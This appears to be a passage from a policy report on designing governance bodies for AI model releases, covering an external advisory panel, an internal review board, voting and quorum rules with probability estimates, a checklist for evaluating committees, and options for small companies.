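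Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Oversight Board's members, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Turner (2026), in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by December 2025.

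These figures are weak evidence that a company would follow a panel's advice about a launch. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a major model could cost an AI company a large share of its yearly revenue. Adopting a recommendation "in part" may also mean very little. *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, The Living Library's assessment of the board's early years, calls the result "a tremendous missed opportunity".

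The duty to reply still gives the board an advantage over most outside critics. In 2026 it tested AI models from several companies and said the companies should publish how they respond to government demands for content restrictions that conflict with human rights law. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the board has no formal way to influence those companies.

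Yoshino and Lemos think an AI oversight body needs at least irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, published reasons and a public reply from the company. They criticise Anthropic's trust for its unpublished agreement and one-year terms. As members of the Oversight Board, they have a stake in its reputation, but the mass dismissal from the US vaccine committee supports their case for removal only for cause.

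Yoshino and Lemos also want overseers to apply standards that a company can't change for convenience. Their colleague Suzanne Nossel discusses AI oversight in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). They report her related objection that Anthropic's constitution, the published principles for its Claude models, has no enforcement mechanism. A panel that reviews releases could address this concern by judging each model against the company's published danger thresholds and reporting every change to those thresholds.

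Access to a company's data and processes matters as much as standards. The Oversight Board's *Working in Partnership* says oversight bodies have a lasting effect only if companies give them that access.

The design for the imaginary company borrows the small panels, the trust and the duty to reply.

| Choice | Rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The company may launch 15 working days after the panel gets the full test report, but must first publish a reply to any advice | The panel can't stall a launch, and the company can't ignore it quietly | The company can still reject the advice |
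| Size | Twelve members, with five drawn by lot for each model | Wide knowledge, but less reading for each person | Different panels may judge similar models differently |
| Threshold | A majority for the recommendation, and one member for a concern | A lone expert may be right | Long or divided reports |
| Quorum | Three of the five | Missing members can add their concerns in writing | Three people may speak for the panel |
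| Alternates | The next names in the draw | Nobody picks a friendly substitute | Less time for late arrivals to read |
| Appointment | A formation committee chooses the first twelve, who choose their successors from public nominations | Management can't reshape the panel | Members may choose people like themselves |
| Removal | Two-thirds of the other members, for misconduct only | Unwelcome advice is not a ground | The panel may protect its own |
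| Procedure | Published reports with dissents, minus details that would help misuse | The public can compare advice with action | Some outsiders learn company secrets |

Members are assigned to panels by lottery because anyone who picks the members can choose the advice. If three of the twelve are captured, a manager who picks the panels can put all three on every panel and control the majority. A random draw puts all three on a given panel only 4.5% of the time.

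Twelve members who each work 20 days a year at $2,000 a day would cost $480,000 a year, and a staff of four perhaps $800,000. Three years would cost $3.84 million. Meta's board had a budget of $20 million a year, according to Schuett and colleagues. Axon paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two meetings a year, that came to $15,000 per member, which pays for very little reading time.

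A company that wants to give the advice more weight can use another option from the same paper, which lets directors override a panel only by a majority as large as the panel's. If four of the five panel members advised against a launch, the directors would need 80% to override them, which is eight votes out of nine, so any two directors could stop the launch.

A workable alternative is for several companies to share one panel. It would build expertise faster and depend less on any single payer, which the FDA votes suggest would reduce bias. But each company would have to trust the panel with secrets its rivals want.

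### The model review board

Staff see most changes long before directors do, so the company also needs an internal body that meets every week. Its main weakness is that members may keep quiet, because managers who want a launch can influence their pay and promotion. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that AI companies' public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

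In this design, the chair comes from outside the product team and reports to the board safety committee. This arrangement is based on internal audit, a team that continually assesses a company's risk management. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes such a team as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board of directors. Auditors shouldn't sit on the review board, because they would then have to assess their own decisions.

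| Choice | Rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No change goes ahead without a signed review, and a case still open after five working days goes to the safety committee | Delay doesn't become approval | Directors inherit slow cases |
| Size | Seven: the chair and one person each from model testing, cybersecurity, biology, misuse monitoring, law and product | One seat for each main kind of knowledge | Seven salaried people in a weekly meeting |
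| Threshold | Two objections send a case to the safety committee | Most doubts get a second look | Some safe changes wait |
| Quorum | Five, including the chair, the tester and a specialist in the main risk | Nobody approves a biological risk without a biologist | Required roles can prevent a meeting |
| Alternates | A trained deputy for each seat | Someone can nearly always fill each role | Fourteen people need training |
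| Appointment | The safety committee appoints the chair, who approves the other members | The product team can't choose its judges | Directors must know the staff |
| Removal | Only with the safety committee's consent | A manager can't quietly replace an objector | Managers may still punish one in other ways |
| Procedure | Simultaneous written votes with reasons, which the safety committee can read | Staff don't have to speak against a superior first | More records to keep and protect |

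Major models go to the safety committee regardless of the vote. For the 50 smaller changes, the main choice is how many objections it takes to send a case there.

The table assumes that each of the seven members privately judges 85% of cases correctly. In the last two columns, a member who has a doubt voices it only half the time.

| Objections needed | Safe changes sent up, all doubters speak | Unsafe changes sent up, all doubters speak | Safe changes sent up, half speak | Unsafe changes sent up, half speak |
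|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | Over 99.9% | 42.1% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 28.3% | Over 99.9% | 9.2% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 99.9% | 1.2% | 63.3% |

Requiring two objections is a better choice than requiring three for a company that can't be sure its staff feel free to object. If half of the doubters stay silent, the two-objection rule misses 13% of unsafe changes, while the three-objection rule misses more than a third. Three looks best if everybody speaks up, because it catches almost every unsafe change and sends the safety committee few safe ones. Under the two-objection rule, the committee would get about 14 of 50 safe changes a year if all the doubters spoke and about 5 if half did.

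Each required role needs a deputy. Without deputies, the chair, the tester and the specialist would be available together only 61% of the time. With one deputy each, the company could fill all three roles 93% of the time.

Unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations, this board can take a decision away from management. That power may lead staff to bargain over objections, or product teams to split a large change into small ones that attract less attention. The chair should be able to combine related changes into one case.

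If seven reviewers are too many, three can do nearly as well under a rule that a single objection sends a change to the directors. When half of the doubters stay silent, the three reviewers refer 81% of unsafe changes and 21% of safe ones. However, one cautious reviewer can send every case to the directors.

### How the designs compare with the 2023 options

Schuett and colleagues mostly list options without choosing among them, because they think the right design depends heavily on the company. There is more reason to choose now, three years later.

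Their advice on removing members has held up best. They wanted removal to require a special majority and a special reason, and never to be a response to a member's decisions. The vaccine committee's members had no such protection. They also warned that badly chosen first members can end a board, as happened to Google's council, and preferred that the company fund the board indirectly, as Meta does through a trust.

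Their figures on size are a poor guide for a committee with binding power. Most of the boards they counted had 10 to 20 members but mainly gave advice. The bodies with formal power at OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller, and the evidence on group size favours five to nine members. Their rule of thumb that more cases need more members suits an advisory panel that splits into groups, but not a committee that decides every case together.

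They call a majority of members a natural quorum when a simple majority decides. If only the votes of those present count, this has the same weakness as Delaware's default, which lets two people decide for a committee of five. They also warn that a high quorum or voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction. The FEC's deadlocks support this, though when a company needs the board's approval to proceed, inaction holds back the company.

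In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board appears to have been the only ethics board that could make binding decisions, and it seemed doubtful that many companies would accept a board with that power. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt a release, but its members are OpenAI directors. No leading AI company appears to have given outsiders a binding vote on a launch, so the doubt was mostly right.

Anthropic's trust shows the limits of preferring boards that choose their own successors, because one trustee still left for a job at the company.

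### A checklist for a committee that decides

Someone judging a committee should look for the answers to these questions in its charter and minutes, and not rely on a spokesperson.

1. Does a model launch if the committee ties, lacks a quorum or never meets? A dangerous model shouldn't.
2. How many yes votes does a release need? The number shouldn't fall when people are absent.
3. How many seats are empty, for how long, and who should have filled them?
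4. Can the committee still vote if two members are ill and a third has a conflict of interest?
5. Who can appoint a majority of the members? No one person or body should.
6. Who can remove a member, and for what reasons?
7. Does any member hold shares in the company or expect a job there?
8. Do enough members share an employer, an appointer or a main source of income to force a release together?
9. When do members get the test results, and can they question the testers without a manager present?
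10. Do members write down their judgments before the discussion and vote at the same time?
11. Can one or two members pause a model that is already in use?
12. Who carries out a halt if the chief executive refuses?
13. What new evidence must management bring after a refusal?
14. Does the committee publish its yearly numbers of refusals, delays, dissents and late papers?

The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could check these answers, but Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work.

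### A company too small to fill the seats

A company with 40 employees and four directors can't staff these bodies, but it can keep the most important parts: the approval rule, at least two votes held by people outside management, and direct access to the people who test the model. It can drop the separate advisory panel and most of the required roles.

One workable arrangement is a contract with three outside reviewers that lets the company release a major model only if two of them vote and both approve. The third is a substitute, which raises the chance that two reviewers are available from 72% to 94%. If each reviewer is right 85% of the time, the pair approves 2.3% of unsafe models and blocks 27.8% of safe ones.

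The contract is weaker than a board committee's authority because the company could break it and pay the penalty. The company could make this less likely by publishing the contract and requiring its directors to explain any breach. Two reviewers are also easier to capture than four directors, so neither reviewer should earn much of their income from the company, and the company's investors shouldn't choose them.

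For smaller changes, three employees can apply the one-objection rule and send disputed cases to the outside reviewers. If the company has no biologist or security specialist, it can borrow one from a university or from another company that doesn't compete with it. If it can't find anyone who understands a model's most serious risk, it should delay that model until it does.
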